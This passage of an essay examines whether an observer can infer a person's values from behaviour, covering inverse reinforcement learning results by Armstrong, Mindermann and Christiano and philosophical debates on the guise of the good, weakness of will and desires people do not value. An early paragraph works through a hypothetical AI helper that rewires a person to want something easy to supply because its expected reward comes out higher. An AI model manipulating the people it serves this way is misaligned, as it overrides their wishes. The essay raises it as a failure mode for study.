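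The contrast with physics isn't absolute. As another reader pointed out, someone who cared about the welfare of angels would care which theory was true. Physicists also have to separate the laws of nature from the starting conditions to work out what would have happened if things had been different. A "law" that merely listed every event in history would fit all the data, but we couldn't use it to work out what would have happened if someone had launched a missile. So physics has degenerate decompositions too, and most people trust simplicity to exclude them. If simplicity works in physics, that may be partly because the world runs on laws, whereas it is far from clear that the human brain contains a reward function and a separate planner.

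Another follow-up essay, *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, takes up this last point. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we treat things as having beliefs and desires because this helps us predict them. According to the essay, we can also ascribe preferences to someone in order to satisfy those preferences, and the preferences that best predict someone's behaviour may be a poor guide to the ones we should satisfy.

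Armstrong and Mindermann show that a powerful helper could exploit the ambiguity. Suppose it can rewire a person to pursue something very easy to supply. One explanation of the person's later behaviour is that the helper has overridden what they want. Another is that they are still perfectly rational and now want whatever they pursue. The helper might give the second explanation a probability of only 2%.

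Suppose the helper gives the second explanation a probability of 2%. The best honest help scores 0.30 on the person's original reward function, while rewiring them scores 0.29 on that function and 1 on the new one. Rewiring then has an expected score of 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.29 ≈ 0.304, so the helper rewires them. These numbers are invented, and a helper that gave the second explanation a probability of 1% wouldn't do it. But the helper can choose what the person will pursue, so it can look for a case where rewiring has the higher expected score.

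### Unlimited data and the easy problem

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar conclusion without a theorem. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, he considers a plan for making AI systems safe in which the system infers a user's preferences from what the user says and does, then tries to improve the world according to those preferences. He likes that researchers can start building such systems straight away. To find out whether the plan could work in the long run, he removes every practical obstacle by assuming unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. Given these, the "easy goal inference problem" is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants.

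Christiano thinks that this problem is wide open, even for a person who makes fairly simple decisions in a toy world. In most of machine learning, a more accurate model is a better one, but a complete table of the person's decisions is already perfectly accurate. A system that used the table to predict the person could imitate them exactly, including their mistakes. To do better than the person, the system needs a model of their errors, so that it can determine which parts of their behaviour to keep and which to discard. Christiano calls this model "the main affair".

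Christiano also doubts that such a model exists in any simple form. IRL researchers usually describe people as rational agents with some noise added, whereas he describes human decisions as the product of many interacting processes that evolution shaped. He thinks that if the brain as a whole is optimising any single thing, it is probably something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone means by a person's values. He expects that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals is about as hard as describing their behaviour completely. He thinks progress in cognitive science might solve the problem, but is more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined.

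Christiano accepts that inference works in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people are nearly rational and a simple model of error is approximately right. He doubts that it could work for designing a city or running a company. His doubt is a judgment about the state of the field, not a proof, and models of limited planning like those of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have made some progress since. However, the researchers who gave the observer those models had already decided what would count as an error.

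### From what is to what ought to be

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to the philosopher David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is, unless we add a further assumption. In their comparison, a person's behaviour belongs to what is, the person's reward function belongs to what ought to be, and an assumption about the planner connects the two.

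What a person wants seems to be as much a fact about them as their height, and sometimes an observer needs only more facts to tell an error from a preference. If someone walks to a café that has closed, it is enough to learn that they thought it was open. But more facts may not settle whether a hungry person makes a mistake by eating cake. An observer could know how strong the craving was, what the person believed and how they felt the next morning, and still have to decide whether the craving was part of what the person valued or interfered with it.

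People judge all the time whether someone's behaviour reflects their values or an error, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they didn't learn these assumptions from observation alone.

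## The thesis that people act only for what seems good to them

People usually assume that others see some point in what they do on purpose. Philosophers have long defended a more general thesis, called the guise of the good, that whatever a person desires or intentionally does appears good to them in some way. If this is true, an observer can assume, before learning anything else about a person, that they see something good in whatever they do intentionally. Someone who takes a piece of cake, for example, must see something good in it, even if only that it will taste nice. But people also smash plates, send messages in order to hurt, and do things they know to be worthless, and since the 1970s several philosophers have argued that the thesis is false.

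### What the thesis claims

Suppose someone fetches some eye drops and uses them. In the survey *The Guise of the Good*, Orsi points out that a brain scientist could explain this by events in the person's brain, and someone else by an upbringing that taught them to obey doctors. But the person's own explanation would be that their eyes felt tired and using the drops seemed a good idea. They may have been wrong, perhaps because they picked up an irritating solution by mistake. The thesis is about how an action seems to the person who does it, so it can be true even if people do many things that aren't good.

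"Good" here covers whatever is pleasant, useful, beautiful, fair or merely the lesser evil. The thesis doesn't specify one thing that everyone ultimately wants, unlike psychological hedonism, the theory that people pursue only their own pleasure.

The thesis is also not about morality. Tenenbaum (2013), in *Guise of the Good*, distinguishes it from motivational internalism, which is roughly the view that anyone who judges an action to be morally right has some motivation to do it. A psychopath who agrees that returning a lost wallet is right, but feels no inclination to return it, is a problem for internalism. His behaviour is consistent with the guise of the good, because he may keep the wallet for the money, which he considers worth having.

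Philosophers disagree about how much the thesis covers. Some apply it to every desire, including urges that a person resists, and others only to intentional action. Some limit it to central cases, so it can have exceptions and still be true, just as "birds lay eggs" is true although many birds never do. In the most demanding, comparative versions, people want an option more the better they think it is, so nobody can want the option they think is worse more than the one they think is better. The usual version requires only that people see some good in what they do, so someone can have another drink because it tastes nice while thinking it would be far better to go home.

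Philosophers also disagree about what it takes for something to appear good. The simplest answer is that the person believes it is good. Velleman (1992) objects in *The Guise of the Good* that a toddler can want a biscuit long before they have any concept of a thing's being worth wanting. Adults can also want something without believing it is good, like Gary Watson's losing squash player, who wants to hit his opponent with his racket. Hawkins (2008), in *Desiring the Bad Under the Guise of the Good*, gives the example of Frances, a badger in a children's book. Frances eats her packed lunch in rotation so that every item takes the same number of bites and she finishes them all together. This ritual appeals to her, though she has no beliefs about its worth.

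Another answer is that desires are appearances, not beliefs. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines look unequal even to someone who knows they are the same length. Similarly, hitting an opponent might briefly look good to someone who knows it isn't. This fits Frances and the squash player, but Hawkins points out that it doesn't yet account for the toddler. Seeing a biscuit as a biscuit seems to require the concept of a biscuit, so seeing it as good would seem to require the concept of goodness. She suggests that small children have a more primitive way of representing things as good.

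*The Guise of the Good*, a later handbook chapter by Tenenbaum, describes a third answer, which avoids the problem by making goodness the formal aim of action, as truth is the formal aim of belief. Someone who believes that it is raining takes this to be true without needing a second belief about truth. Likewise, someone who acts takes the action to be good without needing the thought "this is good". The toddler treats the biscuit as good by wanting it.

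### From Plato to Davidson

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates claims that every soul pursues the good and does everything for its sake. In other dialogues he concludes that nobody does wrong willingly, so anyone who takes the worse course must have mistaken it for the better one. Aristotle wrote that the object of desire is always either the good or the apparent good. Thomas Aquinas and other medieval philosophers held the same view and gave it the Latin formula from which its English name comes. In the 18th century, Immanuel Kant called it an old formula of the schools and thought it certain, at least for people whose will follows reason. Thomas Hobbes and David Hume rejected the doctrine. Hobbes thought that people call things good because they desire them, rather than desiring them because they seem good.

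Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson revived the thesis in the middle of the 20th century, although scholars dispute whether Anscombe held it in quite this form. She argued that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense that asks for the person's own reason. If someone asks a man why he shot the sheriff, "to avoid arrest" is the right kind of answer, and "because I pressed the trigger hard enough" is not. An answer may lead to another "Why?". Tenenbaum imagines someone who is pumping water so that it will flow a mile further south. We would still want to know why the water should go south, but we would stop asking if we heard that children there have no clean water. Anscombe called an answer that ends the questions like this a desirability characterisation.

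Davidson wanted to show how a desire can lead to an action by something like an inference. In one of his examples, a cook adds sage to a stew because he wants to improve the taste and believes that sage will do so. But the contents of this desire and belief, "I improve the taste" and "sage improves the taste", do not imply anything about what to do. Davidson therefore expressed the desire as a value judgment, "it is desirable to improve the taste". From this and the belief about sage, the cook can conclude that adding sage is desirable.

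### The argument from reasons

The main argument for the thesis has three premises:

1. Someone who acts intentionally acts for a reason.
2. To take something as a reason for an action is to see it as counting in favour of the action.
3. To see something as counting in favour of an action is to see some good in the action.

*The Guise of the Bad* (Raz, 2016) argues, roughly, that someone who acts intentionally sees some good in what they do. If Jane eats an apple because it is tasty, she sees its taste as making it worth eating, and the features that make an action worthwhile are the ones that make it good. She doesn't have to be able to put this into words.

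Each premise has critics. Anscombe herself allowed that someone might truthfully answer "for no particular reason". A person who runs their fingers along a wall while walking past it might give this answer. Such cases suggest that the argument covers most intentional actions but not all. Kieran Setiya rejects the second premise because he thinks a person can act for a reason without seeing it as a good one.

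The third premise depends on how reasons relate to goodness. Gregory, in *The Guise of Reasons* (2013), distinguishes the claim that we desire to do only what we believe to be good in some way from the claim that we desire to do only what we believe we have reason to do. Someone might keep a promise because they think they must, without thinking that any good will come of it. Raz answers by broadening "good" to include doing one's duty. This saves the premise, but it makes seeing good in an action little more than seeing some reason to do it.

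A subtler objection is that Jane may know the apple is tasty without thinking of tastiness as a good thing. Raz replies that anyone who understands tastiness as a reason to eat an apple also understands, at least vaguely, that it would be a reason to eat a pear, and that other features could be reasons too. He thinks this is enough for Jane to count as seeing tastiness as a kind of good.

### Wants that make no sense

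Defenders also appeal to wants that nobody could understand. Anscombe imagines someone who says he wants a saucer of mud, but not for any purpose, and can't name anything desirable about it. She calls this "fair nonsense". Tenenbaum notes in the 2013 article that a saucer of mud isn't something a person can do or bring about, so the statement may seem odd only because it is incomplete. Another of Anscombe's examples avoids this problem. In it, someone hunts out all the green books in his house, spreads them carefully over the roof, and says that he just thought he would.

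Warren Quinn describes a man in a state that makes him turn on every radio he comes across, though he doesn't want to hear music or news, or to break the silence. Quinn argues that this urge gives the man no reason to turn radios on, even though it reliably moves him. According to Hawkins, acting on such an urge would feel mechanical and alien, whereas acting on an ordinary desire makes sense to us because what we want seems good to us.

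Boswell (2018), in *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good*, reports the real case of a man named Dave, who was walking down a quiet street at night when he saw a car coming. It occurred to him that he should kneel in the road and let it hit him. At that moment this seemed to make perfect sense, so he knelt. The car stopped just in time. When the driver asked what he was doing, Dave had no idea, and 25 years later he still couldn't explain it. Boswell concludes that the bare thought "I should do this" isn't enough to make an action intelligible to the person who does it.

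On Boswell's account, Dave did not have in mind a specific kind of good that kneeling would achieve. Had he believed that kneeling was the only way to save five people tied to the road further on, both he and we would have understood why he did it. Boswell uses the same idea to answer an objection from Setiya, who imagines a woman who drinks coffee because she loves Sophocles. If we are told only that she considers this a reason, we still don't understand her. Setiya infers that seeing something as a good reason doesn't make an action intelligible. Boswell replies that we would understand her if we were told that she drinks it to honour Sophocles, however strange her ideas about honour.

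These examples show that we expect people to see a point in what they do, but not that they must always see one. A critic can accept that the radio man is strange and still insist that he turns the radios on intentionally. Dave, too, seems to have knelt on purpose. His kneeling doesn't refute Boswell's version of the thesis, which covers only actions that people do for a reason of their own, because Dave had none. But an observer who sees only the kneeling can't tell whether he had such a reason.

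### Doing something because it is bad

Augustine confessed that as a boy he stole pears because stealing was forbidden: "I had no motive for my wickedness except wickedness itself". In John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, Satan resolves after his defeat to make evil his good. Both seem to want something because it is bad, which should be impossible if people only want what appears good.

Anscombe thought we could still ask Satan what is good about evil, and that he might answer that obedience is slavish and that he keeps his freedom by choosing evil. Velleman calls this "a rather sappy Satan". If he is after freedom and glory, he is still pursuing the good and is only mistaken about where it lies. Velleman's own Satan wants evil while correctly judging that it doesn't deserve to be wanted.

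Raz agrees that people can act from bad motives, and that the badness of an action can attract them without their knowing it. He doubts that they can treat its badness as a reason. Someone who appears to do so usually enjoys hurting the victim or hopes to shock an audience, and sees some good in that. Raz allows for one exception, which he calls Luciferian: a person who wants to defy the limits of what anyone can think might try to treat an action's badness as a reason for doing it. This person may irrationally believe that he has succeeded, which would make him an exception to the thesis, or he may have deceived himself about why he acts, which would not. Raz regards such exceptions as harmless, since someone could set out to defy any generalisation about what people can think.

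Michael Stocker's *Desiring the Bad* (1979), one of the papers that turned many philosophers against the thesis, gives more ordinary examples. A rejected lover thinks that if he can't have her, no one will. Someone whose day has gone badly decides to ruin the little they managed to achieve. Stocker argues that in such moods we are attracted to harm itself, not to some further benefit.

Boyle and Lavin (2010), in *Goodness and Desire*, reply that Stocker has misidentified what these people want, which is to get even. Getting even is a form of justice, or at least looks like one to them. Boyle and Lavin say this even of the person who takes revenge on the day, whose desire they describe as a fantasy of getting even. They suggest that the pure sadist, who has no score to settle, is after pleasure or power. The reply is convincing for the lover. But if a defender can always redescribe a desire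 as a desire for something good, it is hard to say what would count as a counterexample.

### Despair and anger

Stocker points out that a depressed person may judge that seeing friends would be good for them and still not want to see them. This counts against the claim that we want everything we judge good. But most defenders of the thesis hold only that whatever we want seems good to us, and the example is consistent with that.

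Velleman's example of despair is harder to answer. He imagines being so bitterly disappointed that every attempt to improve anything seems absurd. He stays at home with the shades drawn and smashes some crockery because smashing it seems utterly worthless. He isn't trying to feel better, since that would be one more absurd project. If smashing the crockery seemed good in any way, even good for someone in despair, he wouldn't do it.

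Velleman adds that the despairing man still cares about doing what makes sense, and that in a mood of despair it makes sense to do what is bad. Kirwin, in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, considers this a large concession, because the man must see smashing crockery as a fitting response to his situation, and so sees something that supports it. Kirwin uses "good" very broadly and thinks this preserves the spirit of the thesis. The disagreement over this example is therefore partly about the meaning of "good", but Setiya also denies that people have to see even this much in favour of what they do.

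Rosalind Hursthouse's *Arational Actions* (1991) describes things people do out of emotion. A woman full of hatred tears at a photograph of her enemy and gouges out the eyes. Other people kick a door that won't shut or ruffle the hair of someone they love. Hursthouse argues that they do these things intentionally but for no reason, since they aren't trying to achieve anything and don't think the action is good. They do them because they are angry or affectionate.

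A defender might say that the woman with the photograph is acting out a fantasy of revenge, as Boyle and Lavin say about the ruined day. That is less plausible for someone who kicks a door. Kirwin describes someone who smashes a plate in anger without trying to express the anger, and sets such actions aside to concentrate on those that people do for reasons. This is a reasonable way to defend the thesis, but an observer who wants to know what a person values can't set these actions aside so easily. A hungry person who grabs a slice of cake may have thought it would taste nice, or may have reached for it the way an angry person kicks a door.

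Boyle and Lavin doubt that any example could settle the matter alone. Defenders of the thesis have known about perverse desires for centuries, and used to describe them as a kind of mutiny, in which one part of the mind presents something as desirable while the others deny it. Whether that description is right depends on what we mean by "desire" and "good", the concepts the thesis is supposed to clarify. Tenenbaum likewise describes the exchange of examples as a stalemate that only more general arguments could break.

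### Whether desires try to get anything right

Velleman's general argument starts from two explanations of why people act. In the story of motivation, a desire and a belief cause an action, as when a cook adds sage because he wants a better stew and believes that sage will improve it. A cook who wanted to spoil the stew could have the same belief and leave the sage out. In the story of rational guidance, a person grasps a justification for an action and is guided by it. Davidson combined the two by treating the desire itself as a judgment that a better stew would be good, which Velleman thinks was a mistake.

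To show why, he looks more closely at the comparison with belief. People who believe something, assume it for the sake of argument or daydream about it all represent it as true, but only the believer is trying to be right about whether it is true. We can assume for the sake of argument that we are five inches taller than we are, but we can't believe it, because we recognise that it is false.

According to Velleman, silly, self-destructive and despairing people all the time desire things they recognise as bad. This would be impossible if desire aimed at what is really good in the way that belief aims at what is really true. He suggests that desire differs from wishing and hoping because it aims at what is attainable. A person can wish for something they know to be impossible, but they can't desire it in this sense.

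Velleman compares desires to shopping lists. Someone might list what the household needs, or what they would buy if they won the lottery. Both are lists of things to buy, but the lottery list gives nobody a reason to go to the shop, because its author wasn't trying to work out what to buy. Velleman concludes that a desire justifies an action no more than a daydream justifies a belief.

Treating desires as appearances answers part of this. A stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight, and what someone desires may likewise still appear good to them even though they think it bad. But Velleman's despairing man acts on his desire and smashes the crockery, whereas someone who knows the stick is straight doesn't conclude that it is bent. To explain the man's action, a defender of the thesis has to say that the man in some sense accepts the appearance, although he sincerely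 denies that what he is doing is good in any way.

Tenenbaum argues that the thesis also explains why acting for bad reasons is a fault. If belief aims at truth, someone who believes on poor evidence fails by belief's own standard. If action aims at the good, someone who acts for bad reasons fails in the same way. In a later paper, Velleman proposed that action aims instead at conscious control of one's behaviour. Philip Clark objected that a person can be in full control of their behaviour whether their reasons are good or bad, so this aim doesn't explain what is wrong with acting for bad ones.

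Boyle and Lavin attack the causal theory of action, which they think underlies most of the opposition to the thesis. Many philosophers hold this theory, in which raising an arm intentionally consists of the arm going up because of the right mental states. If that is all an intentional action is, the mental states only need to represent what the person will do, and there is no obvious reason for them to represent it as good too.

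Their objection is that these mental states must include a desire to do something, and that nobody can explain such a desire without already using the idea of intentional action. Someone who wants to go to the shop may be content if a strong wind blows them there, but they haven't done what they wanted to do, because getting there has to be their own doing. A theory that explains intentional action by such desires is therefore circular.

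Boyle and Lavin prefer an approach derived from Aristotle, which explains what living things do by what is good for their kind. A cat hunts mice because hunting is part of a cat's way of life. Human beings also pursue their good, but through their own idea of what is good. Boyle and Lavin accept that people sometimes desire things they think have nothing good about them, but argue that we can only understand such desires as failures of a capacity to see things as good. Their objection to the causal theory would remove one obstacle to the thesis, though it doesn't by itself establish the Aristotelian alternative. Because their version of the thesis allows for failures, an observer can't use it to conclude that a person saw something good in any particular action.

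### Whether a reason has to look like a good one

Setiya's argument depends on two meanings of "reason". A reason can be something that counts in favour of an action, or it can be the person's own reason for acting, which explains why they did it. People often act for reasons that don't justify what they do.

Setiya argues that to answer Anscombe's "Why?", a person only needs a belief of the form "I am doing this because of that". Suppose someone sends a cruel message because it will hurt the recipient. It can be true that they are sending it for this reason and that the reason doesn't justify it at all. If both can be true, Setiya sees nothing to stop the sender from believing both. The sender then acts intentionally and for a reason, but without seeing anything that counts in favour of the action.

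Tenenbaum replies that two statements can both be true even though nobody could sensibly believe both about themselves. G. E. Moore's example was "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining". This is true of anyone who hasn't noticed the rain, but nobody can sincerely assert it. Kirwin draws a parallel with belief. People sometimes believe false things, and I am no exception, but it doesn't follow that I can believe something while acknowledging that it is false. Kirwin uses the parallel only to show that what is true of people in general may not hold from a person's own point of view, and doesn't accuse Setiya of reasoning this badly.

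This reply shows a gap in Setiya's argument but doesn't show that he is wrong. To show that, a defender of the thesis would have to establish that acting for a reason resembles believing in this respect. "I'm doing this because it will hurt him, and that doesn't count in favour of it at all" is a disturbing thing to say, but it seems less obviously absurd than Moore's sentence about the rain.

### Trivial goods and trivial rewards

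Velleman and Peter Railton also raise a dilemma about the meaning of "good". If it means something definite, such as pleasure or knowledge, the thesis is false, because people do many things for other reasons. If it means whatever people aim at, the thesis is true by definition and therefore uninformative. Hobbes's definition has this second result, since it implies that Augustine called the theft good simply because he desired it, and no conceivable behaviour could show otherwise.

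The greedy planner in inverse reinforcement learning is a close parallel to this thesis. When paired with a reward for whatever the person does, it fits every policy equally well, so the fit gives the observer no evidence about what this person wants.

An observer can avoid this by deciding in advance what the reward may depend on. Suppose the reward must be a weighted sum of a snack's taste, healthiness and price, with fixed weights. If someone reliably takes cake on odd dates and fruit on even ones, no such reward explains the pattern. The observer then has to treat half of the choices as errors or admit that the list of features is incomplete. A philosopher who equates the good with pleasure, health and friendship faces the same choice about the man who turns on radios.

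Clark and Tenenbaum both look for a position between the two extremes. Clark argues that the idea of a good life has its own meaning, beyond being a name for whatever people aim at, even though it doesn't specify what such a life contains. Tenenbaum argues that a purely formal idea of goodness can still constrain how people reason about what to do. IRL researchers sometimes do something similar. The restaurant study, for example, left open which restaurant anyone liked but assumed that a restaurant's rewards didn't change with distance. A reward function under such a condition can fail to fit people's behaviour, even without a list of what people may want. An equally precise condition on goodness is harder to name.

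Even if the usual version of the thesis is true and has content, an observer can infer little from it about what a person values most. This version implies that someone who takes the cake sees something good in it, but they may see much more good in the fruit. It doesn't even rule out an anti-greedy planner, which always picks the worst option, since a person could still see some small good in that option. An observer could infer much more from the comparative version, on which people choose whatever seems best to them at the time. But that version conflicts with weakness of will, where people do one thing while judging another to be better.

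The comparison between goods and rewards fails because a reward needn't appear good to the agent. The guise of the good requires a person to be aware of the good and act because of it, as Boswell stresses, and not just to behave in a way that tends towards it. Without that awareness, the guidance would be blind, like that of a physical system that settles into a particular state. We could describe a marble's path to the bottom of a bowl using a reward for being lower down, even though nothing appears good to the marble.

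A reward function may predict what a person does without capturing what seems good to them. An observer could perfectly predict the behaviour of Quinn's radio man by assigning him a reward of 1 for every radio that is on, although having the radios on doesn't seem good to him in any way. Conversely, Stocker's depressed person may see clearly how good it would be to visit friends but never go, and an observer who considered only the visits would infer that friends are worth little to them.

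## Weakness of will and desires the agent does not value

Philosophers call it weakness of will, or akrasia, when someone acts against their own judgment of what is best, for example by pouring another glass of wine while judging that it would be better to go to bed. The judgment has to be about the options as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) describes a man who picks a chocolate mousse over a bowl of dry cereal, although he judges the cereal to be healthier. This isn't puzzling, because he presumably thinks the mousse is the better dessert overall. His choice would be puzzling if he thought the cereal was better overall.

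If people do act this way, an observer can take a person's considered judgment to show what they value, and treat anything that makes them act differently as an error. Peysakhovich did this when he took the reward of a dieter's slow, deliberate system to be the dieter's true utility. But the observer needs to know what the person judges, and several philosophers doubt that people's judgments always show what they value.

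### Davidson's three principles

In 1970, Donald Davidson stated three principles that each look true but seem to contradict one another:

1. If someone wants to do a more than they want to do b, and believes they are free to do either, then they will intentionally do a if they intentionally do either.
2. If someone judges that it would be better to do a than b, then they want to do a more than they want to do b.
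3. People sometimes act against their better judgment.

Suppose someone is choosing between going to bed and drinking more wine, and judges that it would be better to go to bed. By the second principle, they want to go to bed more than they want to drink. By the first, they will go to bed if they intentionally do either. Together, these principles imply that nobody could intentionally drink while judging that it would be better to go to bed, which contradicts the third principle, that people do act this way.

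Socrates thought that nobody does wrong willingly, so he would have rejected the third principle. Aristotle thought that something like weakness of will happens, but that passion keeps the person from fully making the judgment they act against. Such a person knows better only in the way that a drunk man muttering verses by Empedocles knows what they mean.

The 20th-century philosopher R. M. Hare agreed with Socrates that people do not freely act against what they sincerely judge they ought to do. He argued that to make such a judgement is to accept a command, and that accepting a command means obeying it if one can. The surest way to find out someone's moral principles is therefore to study what they do. This resembles revealed preference, and it gives an observer as little room to attribute error to people as the assumption that they choose optimally. Hare explained apparent exceptions by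 saying that the person either couldn't control themselves or was only reporting what other people think they ought to do. J. L. Austin thought that philosophers since Plato had confused giving in to temptation with losing control, when people often give in quite calmly. In his example, he takes two portions of ice cream at a dinner where there is one per guest. He may be going against his principles, but he doesn't snatch the ice cream or wolf it down.

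Davidson was certain that all three principles, or something close to them, are true. His solution depends on the difference between two kinds of judgment. A conditional judgment is that one option is better in light of some consideration, for instance that a holiday in Peoria is better than one in Paris in light of price. Someone can accept this and also accept, without contradiction, that Paris is better in light of food. An unconditional judgment is simply that one option is better.

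According to Davidson, a judgment that an option is better "all things considered" is still conditional, because it means that the option is better in light of all the reasons the person has considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a detective who thinks that all the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard, but who hasn't yet concluded that Mustard is guilty. The weak-willed drinker judges that bed is better in light of all their reasons, but doesn't reach the unconditional conclusion that bed is better. In a later paper, Davidson identified intentions with unconditional judgments, which implies that the drinker, who drinks intentionally, concludes that drinking is better.

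*A Critique of Davidson on Weakness of the Will* explains that all three principles can be true at once because Davidson applies the second only to unconditional judgments. The drinker doesn't contradict themselves, but they violate what Davidson calls the principle of continence, which is to do what we judge best given all the available relevant reasons. They have a reason to drink, such as the taste of the wine, but no reason to drink rather than go to bed, so Davidson thinks weak-willed people can't make sense of their own actions.

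Weakness of will can lead someone to give up a pleasure, as an example from Davidson shows. A man has just got comfortable in bed when he remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He judges that it would be better to stay where he is, since his teeth are strong and getting up might ruin his sleep. But he can't shake the feeling that he ought to brush them, and he wearily gets up. An observer who assumed that people value whatever takes self-discipline would wrongly infer that the man thought getting up was better.

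### Drinking while thinking it best to stop

The main objection to Davidson's solution is that people seem able to act against unconditional judgments too. Michael Bratman imagines Sam, who is depressed and has drunk most of a bottle of wine, although he needs a clear head early the next morning. A friend asks how he can think it best to drink when his reasons for abstaining are so much stronger. Sam replies, "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking."

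Davidson would have to say that Sam has judged abstaining to be better only in light of his reasons, and hasn't concluded that it is better. Nothing in the story suggests this, and Sam explicitly denies it. Tenenbaum reports that many philosophers reject Davidson's claim that the weak-willed person reaches an unconditional judgment in favour of what they do. Davidson has a partial defence, because he never committed to the exact wording of his first two principles. But if he loosened them enough to allow for Sam, he would no longer need the distinction between conditional and unconditional judgments to explain how weakness of will is possible.

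Other philosophers allow for Sam by rejecting the second principle. Alfred Mele argues that how strongly someone wants something may not match how good they think it is, for example because the thing is close at hand. This fits the evidence on cravings, but it has two problems. First, if a desire makes someone do what they are horrified to find themselves doing, it is doubtful that they act freely, so the case looks more like compulsion than weakness. Second, Hare pointed out that if judgments about what is best had no special connection with action, failing to act on them would be no odder than failing to pick up the roundest stone nearby.

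How much an observer can learn from behaviour depends on how closely people's choices follow their judgements about what is best. On Hare's view, an observer can infer from a single free choice what the person judges best, whereas on Mele's the observer can infer only which desire was strongest.

### Resolutions

Richard Holton argues that philosophers who equate weakness of will with acting against one's judgment have been studying the wrong thing. He calls that failing akrasia, and thinks people ordinarily use "weakness of will" to mean a failure to stick to a plan. The plan has to be a resolution, an intention formed to withstand inclinations the person expects to have later. According to a review of his 2009 book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he defines weakness of will as unreasonably revising a resolution because of the inclinations it was meant to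 defeat.

For example, someone might resolve on Monday to run five miles on Tuesday, because they expect to feel lazy by then. They are weak-willed if they stay at home on Tuesday because they feel lazy, but nobody would call them weak-willed if they didn't run because they broke a leg that morning.

Weakness in this sense and acting against one's judgment can each occur without the other. Suppose a man is convinced by the arguments for giving up meat but goes on eating it. He cheerfully admits that this is inconsistent, and he has never intended to stop. He acts against his judgment whenever he eats meat, but he isn't weak-willed in Holton's sense because he has no resolution to break. Conversely, if the runner persuades themselves on Tuesday evening that a rest would do them more good, they break a resolution but do what they now judge best.

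It may even be possible to act against one's judgment by being strong-willed, which is the subject of Yao's *Strong-willed Akrasia*. For example, a marathon runner who has resolved to finish might keep going out of determination even though she now thinks it would be better to stop.

Holton thinks that no purely descriptive test shows whether someone is weak-willed, because this depends on whether it was reasonable for them to give up their resolution. An observer with a complete record of the person's plans, feelings and actions therefore still needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, in this case a view about what counts as a good reason to change a plan.

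Treating the resolution itself as the person's value doesn't avoid this. Holton describes someone who resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like. Alison McIntyre argues that this person fails at managing themselves if they give in and drink, but that it would be far more irrational to persist whatever the consequences. She also argues that rationalising usually makes weakness worse. If acting against one's judgment were the only serious fault, the lazy runner could avoid it by deciding that running wasn't such a good idea after all. McIntyre thinks a runner who stays at home and admits that they should be running is usually more rational than one who rationalises staying at home.

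Holton has since modified his claim about what people ordinarily mean by "weakness of will". In *What in the world is weakness of will?*, May and Holton report experiments on how people use the phrase and conclude that it has no single definition, but that several factors make people more willing to apply it. They also note that breaking a resolution and acting against one's judgment typically go together, which explains why philosophers confused them.

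### Wanting something without valuing it

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, distinguishes two meanings of "what someone most wants": what they desire most strongly and what they value most. In his example, a squash player who is losing wants to hit his opponent but doesn't value doing so at all. A reward function representing the player's values would therefore give hitting the opponent no positive reward, not even a small one outweighed by the harm.

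Watson illustrates the same point with two men who avoid sex. One values sex but thinks a celibate life would be more fulfilling. The other thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil and sees no loss in frustrating them. An observer who sees only that they abstain can't tell whether either man values sex.

More often, people value what they desire, but desire it more strongly than its value to them warrants. Watson distinguishes a person's valuational system, the considerations that combine with their factual beliefs to produce judgments about what to do, from their motivational system, the considerations that move them to act. The two overlap a great deal, because someone who was never inclined to act on a supposed value wouldn't really hold it. When the systems differ, people can act intentionally and still fail to do what they most want, in the sense of what they value most. Watson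 calls such actions unfree.

The two systems can contain a desire for the same thing. Someone may want to eat because they are hungry, because they need nourishment or because they enjoy it, and these desires have different sources. Watson admits that it "will not be easy to draw this distinction in behavioral terms", because valuing something partly involves wanting it, and wanting something disposes a person to try to get it. An observer of the hungry snacker has the same problem, since valuing cake and craving it both make the person more likely to take it.

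Watson thinks that cravings and values can coincide. Many people value eating when they are hungry, and would feel they had lost something if a tasteless capsule removed their hunger for good. Someone who values cake this way will think, even when they aren't hungry, that it is worth eating when they are. Watson contrasts this with a desire that temporarily distorts a person's judgment. While they are hungry, they sincerely say that the cake is worth it, but they disagree before and afterwards, and regret that the desire influenced them this way. An observer who asks only at the moment of choice will get the same answer from both people.

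### Willing and unwilling addicts

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account relies on second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to abstain, and he wants his desire to abstain to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt calls this last desire a second-order volition. When the addict takes the drug, he acts on a desire he doesn't want to act on, so his will isn't free.

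A willing addict is just as addicted as an unwilling one, but he wants his desire for the drug to move him. According to *Frankfurt's Theory*, he would do whatever was necessary to regain that desire if it weakened. Frankfurt's third addict, the wanton, has no preference about which of his desires moves him.

Some second-order desires are not volitions. Someone curious about what a craving for heroin feels like might want to have the craving without wanting to act on it.

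Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, notes that both addicts lack control over what they do but differ in whether their actions express who they are. That difference is what matters to a helper, because although both take the drug every day, the unwilling addict would be grateful if it disappeared from the house and the willing addict would be furious.

### Which part of the mind speaks for the person

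Watson objects that second-order volitions are just more desires. If someone's desires conflict, to add desires about those desires is "just to increase the number of contenders", and the person may not care which of the second-order ones wins. A third-order desire would raise the same difficulty, and so on. Frankfurt replies that the series stops when someone identifies decisively with one of their desires, which leaves no question about what they want at any higher level.

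Watson thinks this reply fails. If the decisive commitment is just a refusal to continue to higher-order desires, it is arbitrary. If the commitment itself makes a desire the person's own, people could just as well commit themselves to a course of action, and second-order desires would be unnecessary. He adds that people deciding what to do usually ask what is most worth doing, rather than which of their desires they want to act on. An unwilling addict who judges that a life without the drug is better will naturally want to act on his desire to abstain, and his judgment is the reason he wants this.

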